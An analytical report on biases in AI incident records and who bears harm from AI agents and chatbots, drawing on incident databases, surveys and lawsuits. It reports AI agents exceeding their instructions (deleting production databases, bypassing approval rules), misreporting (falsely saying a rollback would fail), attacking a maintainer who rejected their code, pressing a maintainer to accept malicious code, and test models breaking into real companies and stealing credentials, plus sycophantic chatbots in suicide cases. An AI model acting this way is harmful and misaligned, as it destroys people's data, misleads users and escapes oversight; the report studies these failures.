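The overall reporting rate is the product of the six pass rates, where each rate is the share of the remaining incidents that gets through. If 80% get through every filter, 26% of incidents reach the database (0.8⁶). If 50% get through every filter, 1.6% do. A group with the lower pass rates would therefore have a reporting rate about seventeen times lower. Nobody has measured the real percentages, so this example shows only that moderate differences at each step can produce a large gap in reporting.

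A rate of 1.6% can also come from a single bottleneck, for example if 80% of incidents get through each of five filters but only 5% get through disclosure. How much a reform would improve the record depends on where incidents drop out. A law that made disclosure certain would raise the reporting rate to 33% if disclosure is the bottleneck, but to only about 3% if half the incidents drop out at every step.

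Mengesha and colleagues also judge which incidents are likely to survive the whole process. The most likely are sudden, dramatic, novel and plainly the fault of AI, and affect vocal English speakers with resources, in a regulated sector or a fashionable field. Their examples include an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and prompts a company statement, and a self-driving car in a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. They give a middling chance to algorithmic bias cases that reach the courts and to incidents that academic surveys uncover. Slow, diffuse harm to marginalised or remote people in unregulated fields has the lowest chance. They imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever naming the pattern.

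This ranking is informed opinion. One of the researchers, Sean McGregor, belongs to the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, so the group knows the material well, but the paper does not measure how inclusion varies with the victim's income or country. The ranking also combines features of the harm with features of the victim. For example, a wiped database at an obscure company scores high on drama and low on resources, and the paper gives no way to tell which counts for more.

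### The study of posts on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for incidents in users' own posts on X instead of in news reports. Their study, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, covered posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction or lying about finished work.

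The researchers started with a broad search, which found 3,391,950 posts. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested either misbehaviour ("delete", "lie") or alarm ("scary", "omg"), and include an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored 5 or more. To score a 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence of the behaviour, and something related to scheming had to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. This left 895 posts, or 698 separate incidents after duplicates were removed.

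To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 selected posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. That is respectable for such an unclear judgement, though 52 posts is a small sample. The total is also sensitive to the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off one point higher would have left 182.

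The only incident that scored 8 began when an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh was a bystander, but he was also a programmer with his own blog, where he documented what had happened.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold, so an increase in complaints about AI does not account for the whole rise. Growth in use might, since several companies released new agents during those months and the popular OpenClaw software appeared in November. The count would also have risen 4.9-fold if use, the harm rate and the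 reporting rate had each risen 1.7-fold. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes because they do not know how many interactions went well.

The 698 incidents are not a count of control failures either, because the scoring treats an obvious error as noise, even one that destroys a client's files. The count still includes some cases that look like misunderstandings. In one, a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive with years of photographs and client work. The scoring instructions also give no points to a post without a transcript, which excludes most people who describe a loss only in their own words. The basic search terms the paper lists are in English, apart from some emoji.

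Errors in removing duplicates would tend to drop ordinary victims from the count and keep famous ones. Of the 895 posts, 112 concerned the same event, the deletion of the Meta safety director's emails. The software wrongly merged six other posts by different people, whose losses included a mobile app, a set of user accounts and a Downloads folder, because all six mentioned Claude and deleted data. A later review separated them, but it covered only groups of three or more posts, so any two obscure losses that the software wrongly merged stayed merged. The researchers expect few such errors, and the numbers are consistent with that.

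The paper reports that "only a small fraction" of the 698 incidents had reached the AI Incident Database, but gives no figure. It attributes this to the incidents being technical, often causing no easily measured harm, and lacking the human story that attracts reporters. A news-based collection can therefore miss most of the incidents its critics find elsewhere, even among English-speaking users of a large public platform.

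Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that people on X are disproportionately technology professionals and AI enthusiasts. Their data probably over-represents coding agents and under-represents everyday chatbots and the use of AI in health care, education and government. Developers at companies may be bound by confidentiality, and less technical users may not realise that they have seen anything worth reporting. The true rate of incidents is almost certainly higher than the reported rate, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the size of the gap cannot be known without AI developers' monitoring data.

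This account complicates the suspicion that records are more likely to capture harm to the powerful. Banks and pensioners are both likely to have low reporting rates on X, because a bank's lawyers want silence and nobody has told the pensioner what to look for. Independent developers and founders of small technical firms, such as Crane, are best placed to post, and public complaint is often their quickest way to get help. A comparison based on posts from X might therefore make small software companies look more accident-prone than banks even if their agents failed at the same rate. It would probably make a small bakery look less accident-prone.

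The project has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on its findings, the observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) also led with the near doubling. If the total runs to the end of July, January to May averaged 240 incidents a month, so the near doubling partly reflects an unusually low count in June. July averaged about ten incidents a day, the same as the last 32 days of the original study. Unless the observatory has changed its searches or its scoring, reported incidents were no more frequent in July than in early March, even though people had had several more months to take up agents.

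### What one entry stands for

The OECD's monitor then listed the July figures as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry covers more than 300 events from the observatory but gives the affected parties only as consumers and the general public, so readers cannot tell from it whether small firms suffered more than large ones.

Mengesha and colleagues call this kind of entry a composite narrative, and it can make totals wrong by orders of magnitude. They searched the AI Incident Database for deepfake investment scams in the United States, a form of misuse, and found 21 matching entries for 2025. Those entries represented between 23 and 970,166 victims. Databases can also count one event more than once. The OECD's software processes news in a four-day window, so the same event can appear as a new one if papers return to the story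 a week later or a lawsuit begins months afterwards.

Both errors probably distort comparisons between groups. Prolonged coverage of one victim can produce several entries, while small losses among people whom no reporter interviews individually are more likely to appear as a single entry, if at all.

The databases also differ too much for their totals to serve as a check on each other. Atherton reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, while the observatory counted 464 in June and July. But the database covers every kind of AI harm, whereas the observatory looks for one family of behaviours and relies mainly on a model to read screenshots.

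### Unequal reporting in other fields

Low reporting rates are normal wherever reporting is voluntary. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that in the median study 94% of suspected side effects were not reported to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on American surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or to a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. They use this figure to suggest that there are about 20 times as many victims as complaints. That multiplier may be reasonable for a national total, but applying it to each group separately would be misleading, because the reporting rate could be 2% in one group and 10% in another and still average 4.8% overall.

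It is hard to tell whether groups differ in how readily they report problems. If a neighbourhood sends the city no complaints about fallen trees, either no trees have fallen or nobody has reported them. *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) uses duplicate reports to distinguish these cases without sending out inspectors. Once one resident has reported a fallen tree, researchers know it exists and can measure how quickly further reports arrive until the city deals with it. They can use that rate to estimate the delay before the first report, which they cannot observe directly. If reports of an existing problem arrive at random but at a steady average of one every five days, the first report will also take five days on average.

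The researchers applied this to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, even after the researchers allowed for the type and seriousness of the problem. In New York, reporting was faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, denser populations, and larger shares of white residents and college graduates. Everyone could use the same free service, and identifying a fallen tree takes no technical knowledge. The problems of attribution and capture, which are serious for AI failures, hardly arise here.

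The method would be hard to apply to AI agents because it requires several independent witnesses of the same event. When an agent wipes one firm's database, often only that firm knows. The method might work for failures that many people experience at once, such as an outage or a fault in a widely used chatbot. The 112 posts about the Meta director's inbox couldn't be used this way, because nearly all came from people who had only heard the story.

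Differences between countries can be larger still. *Global patterns of adverse drug reactions over a decade* (Aagaard et al., 2012) analysed about 1.36 million reports of side effects that countries sent to the World Health Organization's database from 2000 to 2009. High-income countries sent between 3 and 613 reports per million inhabitants a year, and low-income countries between 0 and 21.

Part of the thirtyfold gap reflects exposure rather than reporting, because the study counted reports per inhabitant and people in rich countries take more medicines. The ranges also overlap. One rich country, with 3 reports per million, had a lower rate than some of the poorest countries, which suggests that money matters less than whether a country runs a working system and doctors use it. The study does show how little one can infer from a near-empty record, since a lack of reports from a country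 is not evidence that medicines are safer there.

The New York result is the better evidence because its method separates the rate of reporting from the number of problems. It found a threefold gap in reporting, but reversing the comparison between groups A and B in the illustration would take a gap of more than fivefold. A wider gap is plausible for AI failures, because they have more filters to pass than fallen trees, and because a software founder in San Francisco and a trader in a country with no complaints system differ more than residents of two districts in one city, but whether it reaches fivefold or tenfold is a guess.

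### When the bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues answer much of this by arguing that a database with a stable bias can still show reliably whether a problem is growing. When an analyst divides this year's count of records by last year's, an unchanged reporting rate cancels out. If one failure in ten reached the database in both years, twice as many records means twice as many failures. Dividing the result by the growth in use gives the change in the harm rate, even though the rate itself is unknown.

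The researchers show how well adjusting incident counts for use can work with self-driving cars in the United States, where companies must report certain crashes to a federal regulator. Reported crashes that involved injury or damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimate that the distance driven grew from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4 even though the count nearly doubled. Their estimate for chatbots and self-harm follows the same pattern.

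The argument is sound for one group over time, as long as its reporting habits stay the same. A legal duty helps keep them the same for the cars. The assumption is riskier for posts on X, where one viral story can lead thousands of users to take a screenshot the next time their agent misbehaves.

A stable reporting rate does not help with a comparison between groups. Dividing group B's recorded incidents by group A's gives the true ratio only if both groups report incidents at the same rate, and whether they do is in dispute. A reporting bias that has lasted for years is stable, and it distorts the comparison by the same factor every year.

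Stable reporting biases can still distort a trend if the groups are lumped together. Suppose that in the year after the illustration, group A still gives agents 900,000 tasks while group B's use grows from 100,000 to 1.1 million. Every harm rate and reporting rate stays the same. Harmful failures rise from 1,100 to 3,100, but records rise only from 184 to 224, because nearly all the growth is among people who seldom report. Total use has doubled, so recorded failures per task fall by 39%, while actual failures per task rise by 41%. Under the classification that Mengesha and colleagues propose, an analyst with these records would label the trend "mitigating" (growing use with falling harm per use), when the correct label is "escalating". A similar error could occur whenever a technology spreads from specialists to the general public.

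If the records identify each victim's group, the analyst could avoid the mistake by tracking the groups separately, which their framework allows, and comparing the trends. Suppose recorded failures per task double among small firms and stay level among large ones, and neither group has changed its reporting habits. Small firms' harm rate has then doubled relative to large firms'. The analyst still could not tell from the records which group had the higher rate to begin with.

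## Small firms, as users and as bystanders

An agent can harm small firms that use it and small firms that have never heard of it. For firms that use AI, official surveys provide a rough measure of exposure, which the incident databases lack. No such measure exists for bystanders, but the security tests of 2026 produced some unusually well-documented cases.

### How much small firms use AI

Small firms are less likely than large ones to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of American businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Over those months, use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Surveys by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and Ireland's Central Statistics Office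 (CSO) also found higher use among large firms, as did Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026).

| Country and period | Smallest firms using AI | Largest firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2026 | under 20% (up to 4 employees) | 37% (250 or more) |
| United Kingdom, June 2026 | 28% (up to 9 employees) | 49% (250 or more) |
| Canada, April to May 2026 | 19.9% (1 to 4 employees) | 27.8% (100 or more) |
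| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% ("small") | 57.7% ("large") |

The countries' figures cannot be compared because the questions differ. Canada, for example, counts only AI used to produce goods or deliver services, while the United States counts AI used in any business function. The gap between large and small firms also seems to be growing. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, a paper for the OECD by Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), cites official statistics in which the gap widened from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025.

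These percentages count a firm of five people and a firm of fifty thousand as one user each, so they are a poor guide to how much work firms of each size give to AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that those firms employed 32% of the workforce covered. Large firms therefore account for more AI use than a count of firms suggests.

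However, small firms that do adopt AI seem to use it more intensively. In the ONS survey, 17% of AI-using businesses with up to nine employees described their use as extensive, against 9% of those with 250 or more, although the large businesses were also much more often unsure. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned 3,500 telephone interviews with businesses in early 2025. Its *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 14% of firms with five to nine employees used AI, and that on average 38% of the staff in those firms used it. Among large firms, 36% used AI, but on average only 20% of their staff did. Multiplying the figures gives about 5 AI users per 100 workers in the smallest firms and 7 per 100 in the large ones. This estimate is crude because it treats every firm in a size class as equally big, but it suggests that although large firms are 2.6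 times as likely as the smallest to use AI, their workers may be only 1.4 times as likely to use it. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) found that about 7% of firms described their AI use as significant, with little difference between size classes.

None of this measures the use of agents, which is what exposes a firm to losses such as a deleted database. DSIT found that 7% of AI-using businesses had adopted agentic AI, which is about 1% of all British businesses. Only 59 of the businesses interviewed were using it, too few for a reliable breakdown by size, and the interviews took place before most of today's agents existed. Bianchini and colleagues surveyed 2,018 small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in twelve countries and classified 76% of the AI users among them as "novices", which use simple off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks. Fewer than one in ten combined complex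 and tailored systems, a category that includes agents. The respondents were customers of online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten, so SMEs in general probably use agents even less.

Nobody has published small firms' share of the tasks that businesses give to agents, or their share of the harm, so harm per task can't be compared between small and large firms.

### Two small firms and Amazon

Individual cases can at least show what happens after an agent fails. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He had been trying the agent out. Fortune reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A code freeze was in place, but it did not technically prevent the agent from changing live data. Replit also did not yet automatically separate a project's development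 database from its production database, so an agent working on the development database could damage the production one.

Lemkin, not Replit, made the failure public in a series of social media posts. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version, would not work. He still recovered the data manually, but Fortune does not report how long that took. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company was separating the two kinds of database, improving rollback and building a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything.

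The false advice about the rollback could easily have done more harm than the deletion. An engineering team would probably have tested it within minutes, but an owner with nobody else to ask might have believed the agent and started over from scratch. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the advice had he known what he later learned about such systems.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Alexey Grigorev describes a loss in which the owner made more of the mistakes. Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records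 what it has built in a state file.

The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped the process, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and gave it an archive from the old computer so it could compare the two sets. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and approved it. But he had asked the agent to remove only the duplicates, so deleting the platform went against his intention and counts as a control failure.

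Grigorev discovered the loss when he checked the platform and found it down. He had automated daily backups, but they had disappeared along with the database, and he had never fully tested whether he could restore them. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan with a one-hour response time, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. This appears to be the recovery that Chandler mentions in connection with PocketOS. Grigorev writes that the records of the older courses would otherwise have been lost for good. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, states that he lost the data but omits the recovery, as does the monitor's summary of the PocketOS case.

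The 13-hour outage linked to Amazon's Kiro agent happened in December 2025. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reported that Kiro had deleted and recreated a customer-facing system. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China.

Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. It described the event as extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions, and said no customer had inquired about it. The rebuttal describes the interruption as brief but gives no duration. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions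 than expected.

Amazon's explanation is plausible as far as access goes, since somebody with the same permissions could have deleted the same system by hand. But the permissions do not explain why the agent chose to delete a working system, and a human engineer might well have chosen otherwise. As GeekWire points out, Amazon also sells agentic tools to its cloud customers, so it had a commercial reason to resist a story about outages caused by AI.

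Amazon took 13 hours to recover, Grigorev took 24, and PocketOS got its data back after about two days. The cases differed more in what stopped working than in how long recovery took. Amazon lost a tool for viewing bills in one region, while Grigorev lost his entire course platform. Amazon's engineers could also repair the company's systems themselves, whereas Grigorev depended on Amazon's support desk.

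The large company could also prevent a repeat more easily. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The agent had bypassed an existing two-person approval rule, which may not have covered the route it took. A firm with one engineer has no peer to do the review. Grigorev now checks every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, and he has built a system that copies the database every night and tests the copy. He could do this because he knows how to build such a system, and the extra work still takes up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

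The order in which the public learned of these failures gives less support to the worry about hidden warnings. Both small owners published their losses themselves within days, whereas Amazon's outage became widely known because a newspaper investigated it the following year.

### Early adopters who chose the risk

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane of PocketOS are hardly the weakest people in the economy. They had the skill to follow what an agent was doing and an audience when it went wrong. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Grigorev's courses have taught more than 100,000 people and that Terraform is part of the curriculum. Lemkin's complaint drew a public reply from the head of Replit.

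They had also chosen to use a new tool early, presumably because they expected the gains to exceed the risks. Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault. The agent had advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, and he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. One could conclude that agent failures currently affect a self-selected group of skilled developers in rich countries, who accept the risk, usually recover their data and report what happened publicly. If so, the losses are small and visible, and it is at best premature to worry about weaker users.

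The surveys partly support this objection. In DSIT's interviews, agentic AI was the technology businesses understood least, and very few could define it. Among businesses that used AI or planned to, 5% had adopted agents. The figure was 10% in information and communication and 12% in a group that combines agriculture, mining, manufacturing and energy, so the early users were not all software developers. Most bakeries and repair shops had no agent with access to a database in 2025, so they could not lose one that way.

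The objection is probably right about the famous cases, but it is weaker for cases in general, because having an audience is one reason these became famous. A bookkeeper who lost client files the same week but had no followers would be missing from the sample. The owners were also the only ones who chose to take the risk. Grigorev's students had not chosen to store their homework where a coding agent could reach it, and the rental firms in the PocketOS case had not chosen this for their data either.

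The recoveries are also less reassuring than they look. Grigorev teaches the tool involved, yet he was saved by a copy he did not know existed. A less skilled owner would have been no better protected beforehand and might not have known whom to ask for help or which support plan to buy.

The objection also depends on who uses AI coding tools now. Tools like Replit's let people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, which Fortune says lowers the barriers to entry. As these tools spread, the typical user will be less like Grigorev. The objection is a good reason not to infer much about ordinary small firms from the cases of 2025 and early 2026, but it also means those cases cannot show that such firms are safe.

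### Bystanders in the tests of 2026

The objection does not apply to bystanders, who cannot have accepted the risk of an agent they did not choose. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three further intrusions, each at a different organisation. Other AI companies have disclosed similar incidents.

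In all three Anthropic cases, testers had given a Claude model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information. They told the model it had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other about how the environment was set up. The intrusions were control failures because, although the testers had told the models to attack something, nobody had directed them at real companies.

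The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and in four separate runs the model attacked the real company. It obtained credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic (2026) added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The people described in those records were also bystanders, even further removed from the test than the company.

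Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to reach the company's database. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same episode and found that it usually continued the attack, so the company may have been lucky that the model stopped.

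Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment. In the longer assessment, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their targets were real, and had acted recklessly. A victim's loss is the same either way, but if the models were biased and reckless, a better-sealed test environment is less likely to remove the risk entirely.

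Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. When Anthropic published its account three days later, it was still trying to contact the third. Anthropic identified the January incident in August, about seven months later, and has since notified all affected parties. The registry's security systems had removed the malicious package automatically, but this did not alert the security company to the theft of its credentials. In its July account, Anthropic said it was helping the victims repair the damage but did not mention compensation.

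The people agents targeted in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise were more alert. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. In the most serious episode, an agent pressed a project maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused to add it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

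The institute's own security staff separately detected the activity on 28 July, when they saw unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users the agent had interacted with. It found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

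### Do agents find the weakest target?

Some evidence from the Anthropic incidents fits the idea that an agent loose on the internet will find whoever has the weakest defences, and that this will usually be a small firm. Anthropic reports that its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Neither of the victims it first contacted had noticed anything. When a model searches 9,000 targets and breaks into one, that one will tend to be poorly defended, whatever the model's intentions.

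Small firms often have poor defences. Bianchini and colleagues found that 46% of the SMEs they surveyed had minimal or no security measures, and that few regularly reviewed who had access to their systems. The survey did not include large firms, so it cannot show how much better their defences are.

Only the research model's search looks much like a hunt for weakness. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had an unlucky name. The security company ran the malicious package because installing unfamiliar packages is part of its business, so it was more exposed than a firm less interested in security. Hugging Face is a major technical platform, and nothing in Anthropic's brief account suggests that OpenAI's models reached it because it was small or careless.

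Anthropic has not published the names or sizes of its victims, partly to protect them. It initially failed to reach one of them, which might suggest that the organisation had no security contact. Organisations without one are often small, but an unanswered message is weak evidence.

Most firms are small, so a list of victims made up mostly of small firms would not show that they are easier targets. Suppose an agent scans 8,100 small firms and 900 large ones, and 1% of each group has an opening that basic techniques can exploit. The agent could then enter 81 small firms and nine large ones. Small firms would make up 90% of the possible victims even though their defences were just as good. To show that small firms are easier targets, a researcher would need to know how many firms of each size an agent tried to enter and how many of those it entered. AI companies could get some of this data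 from their test logs, though a handful of incidents would still be too few for a reliable comparison.

### Volunteers as bystanders

Some bystanders are individuals rather than firms. After Scott Shambaugh rejected an agent's change to matplotlib, the agent attacked him in a blog post. Such decisions benefit the project's users, but the attack was on Shambaugh personally.

Shambaugh's loss can't be measured the way a company's can, because no database disappeared and there was no revenue to compare the damage with. No backup can restore a reputation, and a reply may reach fewer people than the accusation. He could at least answer on his own blog, but a teacher or local official in the same position might not have realised that software had written the post.

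The maintainer in the institute's exercise was in a similar position. Both had to decide whether to accept code from a stranger, and each refused, so an agent trying to get the code accepted had reason to pressure a particular person. Someone making this kind of decision at a large company often has the support of colleagues, a security team and lawyers. Open-source maintainers often make it in their spare time, for software that those same companies rely on. Two cases cannot establish how common such pressure is, but they do show that an organisation's size can be a misleading guide to who bears the cost, because a widely used project may depend on very few people.

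### How often agents fail and how much each failure costs

Nobody has measured whether agents fail more often per task in small firms than in large ones, and there are plausible reasons to expect either result. Small firms prepare less. According to Statistics Canada, 24.0% of AI-using businesses with one to four employees trained existing staff in connection with AI, compared with 68.1% of those with at least 100. Part of that gap is due to size alone, since a large firm can answer yes after training one department. The smallest firms were also about a quarter as likely as the largest to have hired someone with AI skills, and about a third as likely to have used outside consultants or vendors. An untrained owner who works directly on live data will probably catch fewer of an agent's mistakes.

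On the other hand, small firms mostly give AI simpler work, such as drafting advertisements with a chatbot that cannot delete anything. In DSIT's survey, 75% of the large businesses that used AI or planned to use it wanted it for automation, compared with 47% of all businesses that did. Agents with wide access to complicated systems, like Kiro at Amazon, may have more ways to fail.

The evidence on recovery is better, though it comes from only a few cases. In those cases, small owners depended on outside support and on backups they could not access, and the failure threatened a much larger share of what they had. Small firms can therefore be worse off even if agents fail equally often at firms of every size.

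Suppose AI agents cause one harmful failure per 100,000 tasks, and each failure costs $50,000. A small firm with $500,000 in annual revenue gives agents 1,000 tasks a year, and a large firm with $5 billion gives them 10 million. The large firm can expect 100 failures a year, costing $5 million, or 0.1% of its revenue. The small firm can expect 0.01 failures a year, costing $500, which is also 0.1% of its revenue. Averaged over many years and many firms, neither small nor large firms bear a disproportionate cost.

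In any given year, however, the large firm loses roughly what it expected to lose, while the small firm has a 1% chance of losing a tenth of its revenue. Ten thousand such small firms would together lose about as much as the large one, but about a hundred of them would bear nearly all of the loss. Insurance exists to spread such losses, so gaps in cover are more serious for small firms than for large ones. If small firms also recover more slowly, or lose data that a large firm would have backed up, their average loss as a share of revenue is also higher than the large firm's.

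## Chatbot users with few resources

A firm can roughly estimate the cost of losing a database, but some of the gravest allegations against AI companies concern losses that can't be measured in money. Families in several countries say that long conversations with a chatbot contributed to a relative's psychosis or death. Many of these relatives were young or ill, but it is much harder to find out whether they were also poorer, lonelier or less educated than other users.

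### When a chatbot's answer is a control failure

An answer that a chatbot's maker forbids counts as a control failure, even though a chatbot that only talks is not an agent. According to Mengesha and colleagues, OpenAI classes its models' answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm as "desired" or "undesired". ChatGPT therefore falls short of OpenAI's own standard if it encourages suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has also withdrawn an update to GPT-4o for being too sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users when it should have challenged them.

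Many plaintiffs would object to the word "failure". Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe complaints in which American states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. If a company wants its chatbot to flatter people so that they keep talking, the chatbot is working as designed when it does so. But the company may not have wanted the chatbot to encourage a suicide, so a deliberate choice to make it warm can still lead to a control failure when a user is in crisis.

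A control failure may not be the cause of the harm that follows it. For example, a chatbot may give someone an answer its maker forbids when that person would have died anyway. Only the courts have begun to examine case by case whether the chatbot caused the harm, and they have not got far.

Some prominent lawsuits do not fit this category. Edelson (2026), an American law firm that represents plaintiffs, lists a woman whose former partner allegedly used ChatGPT to fabricate psychological reports about her, which would be misuse. The firm also represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was 83 when her son killed her and himself in August 2025. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT confirmed for months his delusion that she was a threat to him. If that is true, Adams was a bystander to a control failure rather than a user.

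### Five disadvantages that need separate evidence

"Vulnerable users" can mean people disadvantaged by age, illness, isolation, income or education. Accounts of the lawsuits usually give the victim's age and often their medical history, because both matter to the legal argument, but include far less about income. Education has received more attention from researchers, who can test how a chatbot answers people with different amounts of schooling.

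Isolation is the hardest to interpret, because it can result from chatbot conversations as well as lead to them. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. A researcher who met Adam only at the end of his life might have classified him as an isolated user without learning whether the chatbot had contributed to his isolation.

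A person can have some of these disadvantages without the others. A teenager in a prosperous family has little experience and little power to seek redress, but may have good doctors and parents who can find a lawyer. Evidence that chatbots harm teenagers therefore does not show that chatbots harm poor people more than rich people.

### The people in the lawsuits

The Raines' case, filed in August 2025, was the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported seven more suits against the company that November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists cases from Los Angeles and San Francisco in a joint proceeding, which lets one judge manage them all. Swift (2026) reported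 in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that OpenAI faced about two dozen suits by late July 2026, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

The joint proceeding included 33 lawsuits on 1 December 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability and do not have to prove carelessness, as under the EU's new directive. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service.

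In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit about a chatbot's alleged role in two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personas, told Webb and Clayton (2026) that it had settled all the claims families had brought over alleged injuries to minors. A settlement may compensate a family, but it means no court decides what the chatbot did or whether it caused the harm.

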